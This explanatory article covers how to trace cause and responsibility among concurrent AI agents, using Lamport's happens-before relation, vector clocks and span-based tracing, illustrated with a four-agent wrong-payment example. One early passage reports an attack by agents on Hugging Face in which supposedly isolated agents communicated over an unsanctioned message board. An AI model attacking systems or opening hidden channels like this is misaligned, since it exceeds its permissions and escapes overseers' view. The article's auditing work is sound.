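# Tracing cause and responsibility among concurrent AI agents

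## Agents, events and the happens-before relation

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work at the same time, often on parts of one task, and affect one another through messages and shared data. When such a system does harm, for instance by paying a false bill or breaking into another company's computers, investigators have to work out which agent's action led to which effect. This is hard even with good records, because the agents run in parallel, often on different machines, and no agent sees everything the others do. Engineers had the same problem with networks of ordinary computers in the 1970s, and distributed computing, the field that studies such networks, has well-developed tools for tracing influence between programs that run at the same time. Many of these tools are based on the happens-before relation between events, which Leslie Lamport defined in 1978.

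### Agents, messages and shared stores

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An LLM, or large language model, is a program that takes in text and writes a continuation. In an agent, ordinary software runs the model repeatedly, and each time the model writes its next step. If that step is a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command, the software carries it out, adds the result to the text and runs the model again.

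The model's context is the text it takes in at each step, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. The model has only its training and its context to go on, so an outside event can affect an agent's next step only by changing what enters its context or what its tools do. Two copies of one model running side by side have separate contexts and count here as two agents. The context window can also fill up. Willison quotes Anthropic's account of a research system whose lead agent saves its plan to a separate memory, because the software cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

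Agents can add to each other's contexts through messages and through shared stores, which are files, databases or task lists that more than one agent can read or change. Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, offers teams of agents that use both. Each teammate has its own context window and messages the others directly, and many of them also coordinate through a shared task list. Agents can exchange much of their information through a store. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that worked on a shared codebase and produced a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions.

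Agents can also open communication channels that nobody planned. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Redwood Research, the safety organisation where Greenblatt works, counts more than 70,000 messages and files that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

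Afterwards, investigators have mostly logs to work from. A log is a list of events, each with a time and usually the name of the agent that acted. An event is one recorded step of an agent: a model call, a tool call, sending or receiving a message, or a read or write.

### A wrong payment by four agents

In a small example, four agents, A, B, C and D, handle a company's purchases. The true price of an item is 900. A shared file holds the payment limit, which starts at 1,000. D pays only amounts within the limit it has read.

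| Event | Agent | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | A | reads a wrong price, 9,000 |
| a2 | A | sends the price to B |
| b1 | B | receives the price |
| b2 | B | orders D to pay 9,000 |
| c1 | C | sends D a routine note |
| c2 | C | raises the limit in the shared file to 10,000 |
| d1 | D | receives C's note and ignores it |
| d2 | D | reads the limit, 10,000 |
| d3 | D | receives B's order |
| d4 | D | pays 9,000 |

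The company has lost 8,100, and the table shows roughly why. A's figure was false, and C's change to the file let the false figure through, since D would have refused to pay 9,000 under the old limit. The note had nothing to do with the loss. Investigators seldom have such a tidy table and must reach the same conclusion from separate logs, with thousands of events rather than ten.

We can ask of any two of these events whether the earlier one could have influenced the later one, whether it did cause it, and whether the agent behind it is responsible for the result. People easily confuse these questions, but each needs its own kind of evidence. Whether c2 could have influenced d4 depends on whether there was a route by which anything about c2 could reach D in time. Whether c2 caused d4 depends on what D would have done without c2, which no log contains. Whether C is responsible depends on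 further facts, such as whether C had permission to raise the limit and whether checking prices was anybody's job.

Recent work on agents keeps these questions at least partly separate. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) arranges them in layers, each depending on the one below: the causal structure of the system, then execution records that follow this structure, then normative judgments. *BLADE* (2026), a method for finding the error in a failed run, uses dependencies between events to choose which handoffs of information to inspect, but does not infer blame directly from them. In a cruder final step, it looks for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have made the run succeed, and names the agent logged at that step as responsible. This result identifies a cause, even though BLADE calls the agent responsible. It may be good enough for debugging, where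 the aim is to find the part that needs repair, but deciding who should bear a loss requires more.

Even the name in the log can mislead. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service and gets back sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. Similarly, in the purchase, the bank's record of d4 would name D, the only agent that followed its rule exactly.

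### Lamport's three rules

Sorting the logs by time is not enough to tell whether one event could have influenced another. One sorted log of the purchase might run c1, a1, d1, a2, c2, b1, d2, b2, d3, d4. Here a1 comes before d1 but could not have influenced it, because nothing from A had reached D when D received C's note. Foldvik (2026), in *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs*, shows the general problem with a four-event counterexample in which two different trees of cause and effect yield the same list when their events are sorted by time. No method can therefore recover the tree from the times alone. For the same reason, the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) holds that logs give chronology, but analyzing dependencies requires a graph.

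Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, built such a graph without using physical time at all. His system is a collection of processes, each of them a sequence of events, which communicate by sending messages. For present purposes a process is an agent. Happens-before, written →, is the smallest relation on the events that satisfies three rules:

1. If e and f are events of the same agent and e comes before f, then e → f.
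2. If e is the sending of a message and f is the receipt of that message, then e → f.
3. If e → f and f → g, then e → g.

The word "smallest" means that only these rules put events in order. Without it, a relation that put all ten events of the purchase in a single sequence could satisfy the rules too. Lamport also assumes that no event happens before itself, which makes the relation a strict partial order. It is "partial" because it leaves some pairs of events unordered.

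By the third rule, influence can pass through intermediate agents. A never sends D anything, but a message connects a2 → b1, B's own sequence gives b1 → b2, a second message connects b2 → d3, and D's own sequence gives d3 → d4. Therefore a2 → d4. Such a chain is called a path. In a diagram, it runs forward along each agent's line and across from sender to receiver. Paths can also join. D's receipt of the order, d3, has two immediate predecessors, D's previous step d2 and B's sending b2. Foldvik's trees allow each event only one parent, so a tree would have to leave out one of these predecessors.

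Lamport also gave the relation a causal reading, in which e → f means that it is possible for e to causally affect f. In a later note on *Time, Clocks and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (1978), he traced the idea to special relativity, where observers can disagree about which of two events came first, and one event precedes another only if it can causally affect it. Relativity considers every signal that could have been sent, up to the speed of light, whereas Lamport counted only messages that some process actually sent. Schwarz and Mattern, in *Detecting Causal Relationships in Distributed Computations*, call the same relation "causality" because it is causal and not temporal. That name is too strong, since the definition establishes only possible influence, and their own gloss is the weaker "may causally affect".

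Before applying the rules to agents, we have to decide what counts as an event. Lamport left this open, but noted in a footnote that the choice can affect the order of events, since a message could count as received when the computer registers its arrival or later, when a program handles it. The same choice arises for agents, because a message can wait in a queue while the model is still writing and enter the context only at the next model call. In the purchase example, "receives" means that the text enters the context, since only then can it affect what the model writes. The first rule also assumes that an agent does one thing at a time. An agent that starts two tool calls at once temporarily has two sequences of events, but Lamport notes that the definition extends easily to a process that splits.

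### Causal past and concurrency

The causal past of an event is the set of all events that happen before it. Schwarz and Mattern's "causal history" also includes the event itself. Two different events are concurrent when neither happens before the other. So for any two different events, either the first happens before the second, the second happens before the first, or they are concurrent (Blanton 2025, *Logical Time*).

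Two events are concurrent if no path connects them, even if they happen days apart. A might read the price on Monday and C send its note on Thursday, and a1 and c1 would still be concurrent. Concurrency is also not transitive. Schwarz and Mattern point out that an event can be concurrent with two others that are themselves ordered. In the purchase, b2 is concurrent with both c1 and d1, yet c1 → d1. Concurrency therefore doesn't divide events into separate groups, and an investigator has to check each pair.

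The causal past of a decision limits what the deciding agent could have known. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies this to a team of programming agents. One agent tests a proposed code change, another looks for security flaws, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge the change. The tester reports that the required tests have passed, and the committer receives the report. Then a further test fails. The tester sends a second report, but the committer merges the change while that report is still in transit.

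The failure is not in the causal past of the merge, so it could not have affected the committer's decision. An investigator whose log is sorted by sending time would see the failure before the merge and might wrongly conclude that the committer had disregarded it. Bollig extends a programming framework for agent workflows so that each agent can check conditions against its own causal past while it runs, and proves that these local checks give the same results as checks against the full graph of events. In his example, the committer's check permits the merge because the latest result visible to the committer is the pass. Whether the workflow should have made the committer wait for further tests is a question about the people who designed the workflow.

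### The payment from messages alone, and with the file counted

The purchase has three messages: the price from A to B, the order from B to D, and the note from C to D. These messages and each agent's own sequence of events order 25 of the 45 pairs formed by the ten events, and the other 20 pairs are concurrent. The causal past of the payment d4 consists of a1, a2, b1, b2, c1, d1, d2 and d3. It includes C's routine note, which D ignored, but not C's change of the limit, without which D would not have paid.

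The problem lies in a broken assumption rather than in the definition. Schwarz and Mattern assume that processes communicate only by messages and share no memory, but the four agents share a file. We can fix this by treating the file as a fifth process, since Lamport notes that even a single computer can be viewed as a distributed system whose memory units are processes. C's write is then a message to the file, and the answer to D's read is a message from the file. The file handled the write before the read, so there is a path from c2 through the file to d2, and from there to d4.

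This path exists because D read the value that C had written. If D had read the file a moment earlier and found 1,000, C's write would have come after D's read in the file's sequence, and there would have been no path from c2 to d2. An investigator therefore needs to know which version of the file D read, and a log entry that records only "D read the limit" does not identify the version.

| Pairs of events | Number | From messages alone | With the file counted |
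|---|---|---|---|
| any two of a1, a2, b1, b2 | 6 | ordered as listed | the same |
| c1 with c2 | 1 | c1 first | the same |
| any two of d1, d2, d3, d4 | 6 | ordered as listed | the same |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 with d3, d4 | 8 | D's event last | the same |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 with d1, d2 | 8 | concurrent | concurrent |
| a1, a2, b1, b2 with c1, c2 | 8 | concurrent | concurrent |
| c1 with d1, d2, d3, d4 | 4 | c1 first | the same |
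| c2 with d1 | 1 | concurrent | concurrent |
| c2 with d2, d3, d4 | 3 | concurrent | c2 first |

The file changes three of the 45 pairs, including c2 and d4, which leaves 28 ordered pairs and 17 concurrent ones. The events of A and B can still interleave with c1, c2, d1 and d2 in any way, and c2 can come before or after d1. The happens-before relation therefore allows 140 different sequences of the ten events, and a log sorted by time shows only one of them.

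Some methods for reconstructing what agents did already include dependencies through shared data. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentTrace, a system that uses execution logs to reconstruct a graph of sequential, communication and data dependencies. The sequential links correspond to Lamport's first rule and the communication links to his second, while a data dependency would link the purchase to the file.

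### What follows from a path, and from the lack of one

People draw two inferences from a graph of this kind, both stated in Ben-Zvi's *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems* (2011). If there is no path from e to f, e cannot be a cause of f "under any interpretation of causality", because no effect of e has reached the place where f occurs. If there is a path, e is a potential cause of f but not necessarily an actual one.

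The negative inference is the stronger of the two, and it needs no theory of causation. But it holds only if the graph contains every channel and every record in it is true. The messages-only graph of the purchase has no path from c2 to d4, so an investigator who trusted it would clear C of any part in the payment. Lamport gives an older example of the same problem. Someone enters a request at one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a second request at another computer. The system may well place the second request ahead of the first, because it has no record of the call. A false record does equal damage. If C could delete its write from the file's history, the investigator would have only the three messages and would again clear C.

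Ben-Zvi adds a subtler exception. Lamport's analysis is for asynchronous systems, where a message can take any length of time to arrive. When processes share a clock and message delays have known limits, the passing of time is also "a medium by which causal influence may fan out". Suppose D had orders to pay at noon unless somebody objected. An agent that kept silent would then have affected the payment, though no message would show it. Agents commonly receive instructions with deadlines, so an investigator should look for them before relying on a missing path.

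The positive inference needs less information from the records but supports a weaker conclusion. A path from c1 to d4 exists in both versions of the graph, even though the note made no difference. Ben-Zvi gives two general reasons why an event may not have caused a later one despite a path between them. The later event may have been nondeterministic, or it may have depended on other events. Both reasons apply fairly strongly to agents, because their models usually generate text partly at random and their contexts contain much that is irrelevant to the next step.

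A third reason is specific to agents. Lamport's first rule places everything an agent has done, however long ago, in the causal past of its next step. Anthropic's guide to context engineering describes software that summarises a long history and starts a new context from the summary, or deletes the results of old tool calls. After that, an event can be in the agent's causal past even though none of its text remains in the context. The event may still have had an effect through the summary or through something the agent did in the meantime, so the rule is right to count it as a possible cause. But when an agent has worked for days, an old event can be very unlikely to have had any effect.

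The two inferences also go wrong in different ways. A missing link can remove a real cause from the list of possible causes, as it removed c2, while an idle path only makes the list longer, which is a reason to record too many links rather than too few. But the longer list may rule nothing out. With the file counted, the causal past of d4 contains all nine of the other events in the purchase, including both c1 and c2. Telling those two apart requires asking what D would have done if C had never sent the note, and what D would have done if C had left the limit alone.

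## What logical and physical clocks can and cannot tell

Following paths through a graph shows whether one event happened before another, but this requires the whole graph, which no agent has while it works. Logical clocks are a quicker method. They are counters that give every event a number, or a list of numbers, and comparing the numbers of two events gives some information about their order. The software around the model keeps the counters and attaches them to messages, so they need not take up room in an agent's context.

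### One number per event

Lamport's 1978 paper gives a logical clock with a single counter per agent and two rules:

1. Increase the counter between any two successive events of the agent.
2. Attach the counter's value to every message. When a message arrives, raise the receiver's counter above the attached value if it is not above it already.

Numbers then always rise along a path, so if e → f, e has a lower number than f. Lamport calls this the Clock Condition. In the purchase, D's counter is at 3 after D reads the limit. B's order arrives with the number 4, so d3, the receipt of that order, gets the number 5.

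A lower number does not show that one event could have influenced another. The wrong price, a1, gets a 1 and D's receipt of the note, d1, gets a 2, though neither could have influenced the other. Of the 20 pairs that are concurrent in the messages-only graph, 15 get different numbers and so look ordered. Choosing the numbers differently would not solve this, because concurrent events cannot always have equal numbers. The order, b2, is concurrent with both c1 and d1, so both would need b2's number, but c1 must have a lower number than d1 because c1 → d1.

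A scalar clock can therefore rule out influence in only one direction. Since b2 has timestamp 4 and d1 has timestamp 2, no recorded path leads from b2 to d1, but one may lead from d1 to b2. Lamport instead wanted all processes to agree on a single order of events, for instance to grant a shared resource in the order of the requests. Any order that respects happens-before is enough for this, and he broke ties by an arbitrary ranking of the processes.

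### One number for every agent

In 1988, Fidge, in *Timestamps in Message-Passing Systems That Preserve the Partial Ordering*, replaced the single counter with a list of counters, one for each process. Mattern proposed nearly the same clock at about the same time. Schwarz and Mattern credit no single inventor, since database researchers had used similar lists in the early 1980s. Their version of this vector clock has four rules:

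1. All entries start at zero.
2. At each of its events, an agent adds 1 to its own entry.
3. Every message carries the sender's whole list, as it stands after the send.
4. On receiving a message, the agent adds 1 to its own entry as usual, and then keeps, for every entry, the larger of its own value and the message's.

Applied to the messages in the purchase, the two clocks give these values:

| Event | Scalar clock | Vector clock (A, B, C, D) |
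|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | (1,0,0,0) |
| a2 | 2 | (2,0,0,0) |
| b1 | 3 | (2,1,0,0) |
| b2 | 4 | (2,2,0,0) |
| c1 | 1 | (0,0,1,0) |
| c2 | 2 | (0,0,2,0) |
| d1 | 2 | (0,0,1,1) |
| d2 | 3 | (0,0,1,2) |
| d3 | 5 | (2,2,1,3) |
| d4 | 6 | (2,2,1,4) |

The payment's list, (2,2,1,4), means that its causal past contains two events of A, two of B and one of C, and that the payment is D's fourth event. Each agent's events form a sequence, so these counts identify every event in the causal past. The one event of C, for example, must be its first, c1.

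We compare two events by comparing their lists entry by entry. Schwarz and Mattern prove that e → f exactly when no entry of e's list is larger than the same entry of f's and the lists differ. If each list is larger somewhere, the events are concurrent. No entry of a2's list is larger than the same entry of d4's, so a2 → d4. But c2 has a 2 in C's entry where d4 has a 1, and d4 is larger in the other three entries, so c2 and d4 are concurrent. If we know which agents acted, we only need to compare one entry. An event of agent i happened before an event of another agent exactly when its value in entry i is no larger than the other event's value there. C's entry is therefore enough to rule out a path from c2 to d4.

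That result is correct for the messages but wrong for the purchase, because D learned of C's change through the file. The clock omits that link, as does the graph it summarises. To include it, the file would have to store C's list with the new limit and return both to D. Then d2 would become (0,0,2,2) and d4 would become (2,2,2,4), and c2 would correctly compare as earlier than the payment.

Fidge's rules differ slightly, which matters when investigators combine logs. On receipt, his clock sets the sender's entry to one more than the value received, and his test requires the earlier event's entry to be strictly smaller. Under these rules d4 gets (3,3,2,4), and c2, which still has a 2 in C's entry, correctly fails the test. But an investigator who applied Schwarz and Mattern's test to Fidge's values would wrongly conclude that c2 happened before d4, because both entries are 2, even though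 no message connects the two events.

### How long the list must be

With 1,200 agents and 8-byte counters, every message carries 9.6 KB of clock data. For the roughly 70,000 messages and files that OpenAI's agents exchanged in July, this would have added up to about 670 megabytes, which is manageable. Storing a full list with every logged event would take far more space. If each of the 1,200 agents logged 10,000 events, the lists alone would fill 115 gigabytes.

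Charron-Bost (1990) proved in *Concerning the size of clocks* that a clock that always detects concurrency among n processes needs n entries in the worst case. Ward's *On the Scalability of Monitoring and Debugging Distributed Computations* describes the worst case, in which every process sends a message to all the others except its left-hand neighbour. An example is n agents in a ring that all send these messages before any of them reads anything.

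Take an agent X and its left-hand neighbour Y. X's first send is concurrent with Y's last receipt, because Y hears from everyone except X. The first send of every other agent does precede Y's last receipt. Now suppose we give each event a list of k numbers and compare lists entry by entry. Since X's send does not precede Y's last receipt, there must be some entry in which the send has the larger number. No second agent X′, with left-hand neighbour Y′, can rely on the same entry. In that entry:

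- X's send would exceed Y's last receipt,
- which is at least as large as the send of X′, since X′ does write to Y (or is Y),
- which would exceed the last receipt of Y′,
- which is at least as large as X's send, since X does write to Y′ (or is Y′).

X's send would then exceed itself, which is impossible. Each of the n agents therefore needs its own entry, so k is at least n.

The list can be packed into one number, but the bound still applies. Charron-Bost mentions a coding in which each process is assigned a prime, each prime is raised to the power of that process's entry, and the results are multiplied. With the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7, the payment (2,2,1,4) becomes 432,180. One event happened before another if its number divides the other's. Event a2 happened before the payment because its number, 4, divides 432,180, but c2 did not, because its number, 25, doesn't. The number grows very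 large, however, and the order it encodes is as complex as before.

Ward considers the worst case unrealistic and measured ordinary distributed programs instead. Programs with up to 300 processes always needed fewer than 10 numbers per event, and two are enough if every process simply broadcasts to all the others. The numbers give an event's position in several sequences of all the events, chosen so that e → f exactly when e comes before f in every sequence. But choosing the sequences requires the finished run, so an agent cannot attach these numbers to a message while it works. Ward's figures also may not carry over to agents, because his programs mostly had fixed communication patterns, whereas agents can decide whom to write to.

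Other methods save space by keeping the full list out of messages. Schwarz and Mattern describe one by Singhal and Kshemkalyani, in which each message contains only the entries that have changed since the sender last wrote to the same receiver. It requires messages to arrive in the order they were sent. In another, by Fowler and Zwaenepoel, each message carries only the sender's own count, which takes 8 bytes, and the full lists must be computed later from all participants' logs.

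Another option is to accept some errors. *Plausible clocks* (Torres-Rojas and Ahamad, 1999) proposes clocks whose size does not depend on the number of processes. A simple version lets several agents share an entry. If A and C share the first of two entries in the purchase, and B and D share the second, a1 gets (1,0) and d1 gets (1,1), so A's misreading of the price wrongly appears to precede D's receipt of C's note. Bloom clocks can make the same kind of error. A Bloom clock has a fixed number of counters, and each event raises a few of them, chosen by a hash function that turns the event's name into seemingly random positions. The more events there are, the more often one list of counters exceeds another by accident.

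Both kinds of clock sometimes put concurrent events in order, but they always order events connected by a recorded path. For an investigator, a false ordering is safer than a missed path. With 100 counters, a message carries 800 bytes rather than 9,600. An investigator could use such a clock to rule out most pairs of events, then check the rest against the full records.

### Which agents get an entry

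Logical clocks depend on knowing what counts as one agent. In Lamport's 1978 model, a process is a sequence of events, and software that starts, copies and rewinds agents can break that sequence. Each entry in a vector clock should therefore belong to one unbroken sequence of events rather than to a model, a role or a name in the log.

Subagents are the easy case. Schwarz and Mattern treat a new process as one that was present but silent until it received an activation message. A subagent's instructions are that message, so the subagent starts with its parent's list and adds its own entry. Fidge lets each process add an entry to its list when it first receives information about a new process, directly or through others, and treats a missing entry as zero. He requires only that every process have a unique name.

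Forking an agent, which means copying it together with its context, is more dangerous because both copies may keep the old name. Suppose the software forks B after b1, when its list is (2,1,0,0). One copy orders D to pay, and the other warns A that the price looks wrong. These events happen in different agents, but both get the list (2,2,0,0). When D receives the order, B's entry in D's list rises to 2, and the comparison test then wrongly places the warning in the causal past of the payment. It looks as if D could have known of a warning that never reached it. Giving one copy a new entry at the fork prevents this mistake, and both copies correctly keep the shared history up to b1.

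Summarising an agent's context does not require a new clock entry, because the same sequence of events continues. Adding one would not change any causal past either, because the agent that writes the summary has the whole history in its own causal past. The summary should still be logged as an event, so that an investigator can see what text the agent had to work with after that point.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does require a new entry. If engineers return D to the state saved after d2 and restore its clock as well, its next event will have the same number as the abandoned d3. Lamport and Fidge both forbid setting a clock back. Continuing the old list from d4 would avoid the duplicate, but it would put d3 and d4 in the causal past of an agent whose context contains neither. D should restart from the saved list, (0,0,1,2), with a fifth entry for its new sequence. However, if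 the engineers restored D because they had seen the wrong payment, then d4 influenced the restored agent through them, and their command should count as a message with d4 in its past.

A system that keeps starting short-lived subagents will keep lengthening its lists. Interval tree clocks avoid this by letting agents pass their entries to other agents. The first agent owns the whole interval from 0 to 1. When it starts another agent, it gives the new agent part of its share, and an agent that finishes can hand its share back. Each event raises a count somewhere within the acting agent's share, and one event happened before another if none of its counts are higher and at least one is lower. These clocks are exact and need no central register of names. But an agent that crashes never returns its share, so small fragments can pile up. Shares also move between agents, so the clock value does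 not identify the agents whose events it counts, and the log has to name them separately.

### Physical time

Most logs have no logical clock, only the date and time from the machine where the agent ran. Two machines' clocks seldom match exactly, and the difference between them is called clock skew. If A's clock is three seconds ahead of B's, A may send the price at 12:00:05 by its own clock and B may receive it, one second later, at 12:00:03 by its own. Sorting by time then puts the receipt before the send.

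Lamport showed that to prevent this, the skew between any two physical clocks must, in effect, stay below the shortest time a message can take between their processes. He put the error of a typical crystal clock at no more than a millionth of a second per second. If the fastest message takes half a millisecond, two such clocks drifting in opposite directions can break the condition after about four minutes, so machines have to keep resynchronising. A model call usually takes seconds, so modest skew will seldom reverse the apparent order of two agents' decisions, but it can easily reverse the order of the sends, receipts and file operations between them.

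Even perfect clocks could not prove that one event influenced another, because the times of two events don't show whether there was a route between them. But physical time can rule out influence through any channel, since nothing arrives before it is sent, while a vector clock can rule out only influence through messages that carry its timestamps. If C changed the limit ten minutes after D paid, and their clocks never differed by more than a second, the change did not cause the payment, whatever files or message boards the agents shared. If the change came a minute before the payment but the vector clock shows the two as concurrent, an investigator should look for an unrecorded route before clearing C.

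Hybrid logical clocks combine a time with a counter. At each event, the time becomes the latest of the agent's physical clock reading, the agent's previous hybrid time and, on a receipt, the hybrid time in the message. The counter returns to zero if the physical clock alone supplies the latest time. Otherwise, it becomes one more than the highest counter that came with that time. In the example with skew, the send gets (12:00:05, 0) and the receipt gets (12:00:05, 1), so they stay in the right order. The values also remain close to real time if the skew is small, which makes them convenient for searching logs. But like Lamport's counters, they put all events in a single sequence, even concurrent ones.

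| Clock | Size per message with 1,200 agents | If e → f, is e's value always lower? | Does a lower value for e prove e → f? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamport's scalar clock | 8 bytes | yes | no |
| Vector clock | 9.6 KB | yes | yes |
| Interval tree clock | varies as agents come and go | yes | yes |
| Plausible or Bloom clock, 100 counters | 800 bytes | yes | no |
| Hybrid logical clock | about 8 bytes | yes | no |
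| Physical clock | about 8 bytes | only if skew is small enough | no |

In this table, e → f refers to paths through messages that carry the clock, and every answer assumes the software follows the rules.

### Vector clocks in an agent workflow

Bollig's Causal Past Logic uses vector clocks to let an agent check conditions against its own causal past. These conditions, called guards, determine which branch of a workflow the agent takes next. A guard can read another agent's variable as it stood at that agent's latest event in the causal past. In the example of the committer that merges code changes, one condition is @TestRunner.candidate = candidate, which is true if the last version the tester worked on, as far as the committer can see, is the version now up for merging. Without this condition, the committer could rely on an old pass to merge code that somebody changed after the test.

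Guards can also depend on another agent's history. The operator "since" is true if one condition held at some point and another has held ever since. The committer's guard requires that the tester's status was "passed" at some point and has been neither "failed" nor "pending" since. The guard has a matching condition for the security check.

To evaluate a guard, each agent's software keeps a vector clock and a table with a row for every agent. A row records which parts of the guards were true at that agent's latest visible event, along with the variables the guards use. Every message carries the clock and the table. The receiver copies a row only if the message's clock has a higher count for that agent, so an old message that arrives late cannot overwrite newer information. The software then updates the receiver's own row. To evaluate "since", it needs only the present values and the result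 at the agent's previous event, so it never searches the history.

Bollig used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check the proof that this procedure gives the right answers. In his tests, the guard for code review, with four agents, took 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds per event, which is negligible beside a model call, and added 1.2 KB to each message. Message size is the greater obstacle. With a guard of 16 conditions, going from 2 to 32 agents raised the data per message from 1.1 to 17 KB. At the same rate, 1,200 agents would need about 640 KB per message, far more than the 9.6 KB for the clock alone. Bollig notes that agents could omit the clock entries of agents that no guard mentions.

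The timings come from synthetic events and leave out encoding and sending the messages. In a separate test, a coding agent running GPT-6 Astra wrote guards from short descriptions, three times for each of two tasks. One task was to read a coin toss recorded by a distant agent, and the other needed "since". All six final workflows gave the expected results. In one run, the coding agent first applied "since" to the wrong agent's history, but its own tests exposed the error. Neither task required the guard to check that a result belonged to the right version, which the committer's guard must do. Bollig did not report how often guards prevent mistakes in real agents' work. His proof assumes that each message arrives with exactly the data its sender attached.

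A guard could help even where the clock misses a channel, as in the purchase. Suppose C's software stores the current limit as a variable, and D may pay only if @C.limit = limit, meaning that C's latest limit visible to D matches the one D has read. When D is about to pay, the latest event of C that it can see is the routine note, which C sent when the limit was still 1,000. D has read 10,000 from the file, so the guard blocks the payment. After a legitimate increase, the guard would also block payment until C sent D another message.

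## Traces and spans in working agent systems

The tools that companies use to monitor agents mostly record spans and rarely keep vector clocks. A span describes one timed operation, such as a model call or a payment, and usually gives the identifier of the operation that started it. An investigator can follow these identifiers back from the payment to the order, then to the request behind the order. Spans add far less data to each message than vector clocks do, but they leave out many of the paths in the happens-before relation.

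### How Dapper traces a request

The usual design comes from Dapper, Google's tracing system. Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues (2010), in *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure*, explain that one web search could involve thousands of machines, so an engineer might see that a search was slow without knowing which service was at fault. Dapper therefore groups everything that Google's machines do for one request into a trace. Each span in the trace contains:

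- a trace identifier, which all spans in the trace share
- a span identifier of its own
- a parent identifier, which is the span identifier of the operation that started this one (the first span, called the root, has none)
- a name, a start time and an end time
- optional annotations, such as the name of the database table that a program used

Newer systems call such extra details attributes. They also allow links, which refer to spans other than the parent.

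When one program calls another, Dapper creates a span for the call and sends the trace and span identifiers with the request. If the receiver makes further calls, each gets a new span with the receiver's span as its parent. Each machine writes its spans to a local file. A collector later gathers the spans with the same trace identifier and uses the parent identifiers to arrange them into a tree, so no program needs the whole tree while it runs.

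Dapper also uses the order of sends and receipts to limit errors from clock skew. A server receives a request after the client sends it and replies before the client receives the answer, so the client's send and receive times are the earliest and latest possible times for the server's records.

Most programmers at Google did not have to do anything to get these traces, because the company built Dapper into the few libraries that nearly all its programs used to communicate. Only 73 of thousands of applications needed programmers to pass some identifiers along by hand.

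### The traceparent header

Tools from different companies can join their spans into one trace only if they send the identifiers in the same format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, adopted such a format in February 2020. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header called traceparent, a line of text that travels with a web request. One of its examples is `00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`, which has four fields:

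| Value | Field | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | version | the version of the format |
| 4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736 | trace-id | the trace identifier, 16 bytes long |
| 00f067aa0ba902b7 | parent-id | the identifier of the sender's span, 8 bytes long |
| 01 | trace-flags | the last bit is 1, so the sender may have recorded its span |

If B's order to D carries this header, D's software keeps the trace-id, creates a span with a new identifier, and records 00f067aa0ba902b7 as that span's parent. If D then calls the bank, its software sends the same trace-id, with the identifier of D's span as the new parent-id. A receiver that gets no valid header starts a new trace.

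The header always takes 55 characters, while a vector clock grows with the number of agents. But the header contains only the latest step of the chain. D's span gives only B's identifier, so an investigator also needs B's span to find out whether A's price led to D's payment. With vector clocks, the lists of the two events would be enough.

### The purchase as three traces

A trace of the purchase depends on what started each piece of work. Suppose that a purchase request set A to work, that C was reviewing the company's purchasing rules, and that D checked the limit as a matter of routine. The software would then record three traces:

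| Trace | Span | Parent | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase | A looks up the price | none | a1, a2 |
| Purchase | B orders the payment | A looks up the price | b1, b2 |
| Purchase | D pays | B orders the payment | d3, d4 |
| Rules review | C reviews the rules | none | c1, c2 |
| Rules review | D handles C's note | C reviews the rules | d1 |
| Limit check | D checks the limit | none | d2 |

The payment has one parent, B's order, and the order's parent leads to A's wrong price. An investigator can therefore trace the figure of 9,000 to its source in two steps. But C's change to the limit is in another trace, and no parent identifier connects it to the payment.

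Putting everything into one trace would not solve this. If a coordinating agent had started all four agents, their spans would share its trace identifier, but C's change would still be on a different branch from the payment. The shared identifier would show that the two events have a common origin, but not that a path connects one to the other.

### Several inputs and one parent

D's decision to pay depended on both the order and the limit, but a span, like an event in Foldvik's trees, can have only one parent. Sigelman and colleagues had the same problem with programs that handle several requests together, for instance by writing them to disk in one operation. Only one of the requests then appears responsible for the whole operation. Similarly, an agent's next step often takes in several waiting messages, but the span for that step can have only one of the senders' spans as its parent.

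Span links partly solve this problem. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that provides common formats and software for tracing, lets a span have any number of links. Each link contains the trace and span identifiers of another span, which may belong to a different trace. Two links would repair the record of the purchase, one from D's payment to D's limit check and one from the limit check to C's review of the rules. They would give an investigator a path from c2 to d4.

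D's software can easily add the link between D's own spans because it created both. To link to C's span, it needs C's identifiers, so the file would have to store them next to the limit, just as it would have to store C's vector clock. Every request that carries the header supplies a parent, but developers have to program each kind of link. A link also refers to a whole span. If C's review lasted all day, the link would not show which of C's actions came before D's check, so it is better to give every read and write its own span.

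### Parents compared with happens-before

If we count the file, happens-before orders 28 pairs of events in the purchase. The parent identifiers, together with the order of events inside each span, give only 17 of them. The 11 missing pairs are five among D's own events, three between C's note and D's later events, and three between C's change to the limit and D's later events.

An investigator can recover some of these if every span identifies the agent that acted. Sorting D's events by D's own clock restores the five pairs among them. Because C's note reached D at d1, the sorting also puts the note before everything D did afterwards. The total is then 25, the same as in the graph built from messages alone. Only the three pairs that depend on the file are still missing, and the two links supply those.

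The parent relation keeps information about purpose but discards information about order. It shows that D paid because B asked for a payment, whereas under happens-before, B's request and C's idle note are both just events in D's past. Tracing the payment back through its parents alone correctly leaves out the note, but it also leaves out C's change. The resulting short list is usually what an engineer wants when examining a slow web search, but it can be too short for an investigation of harm.

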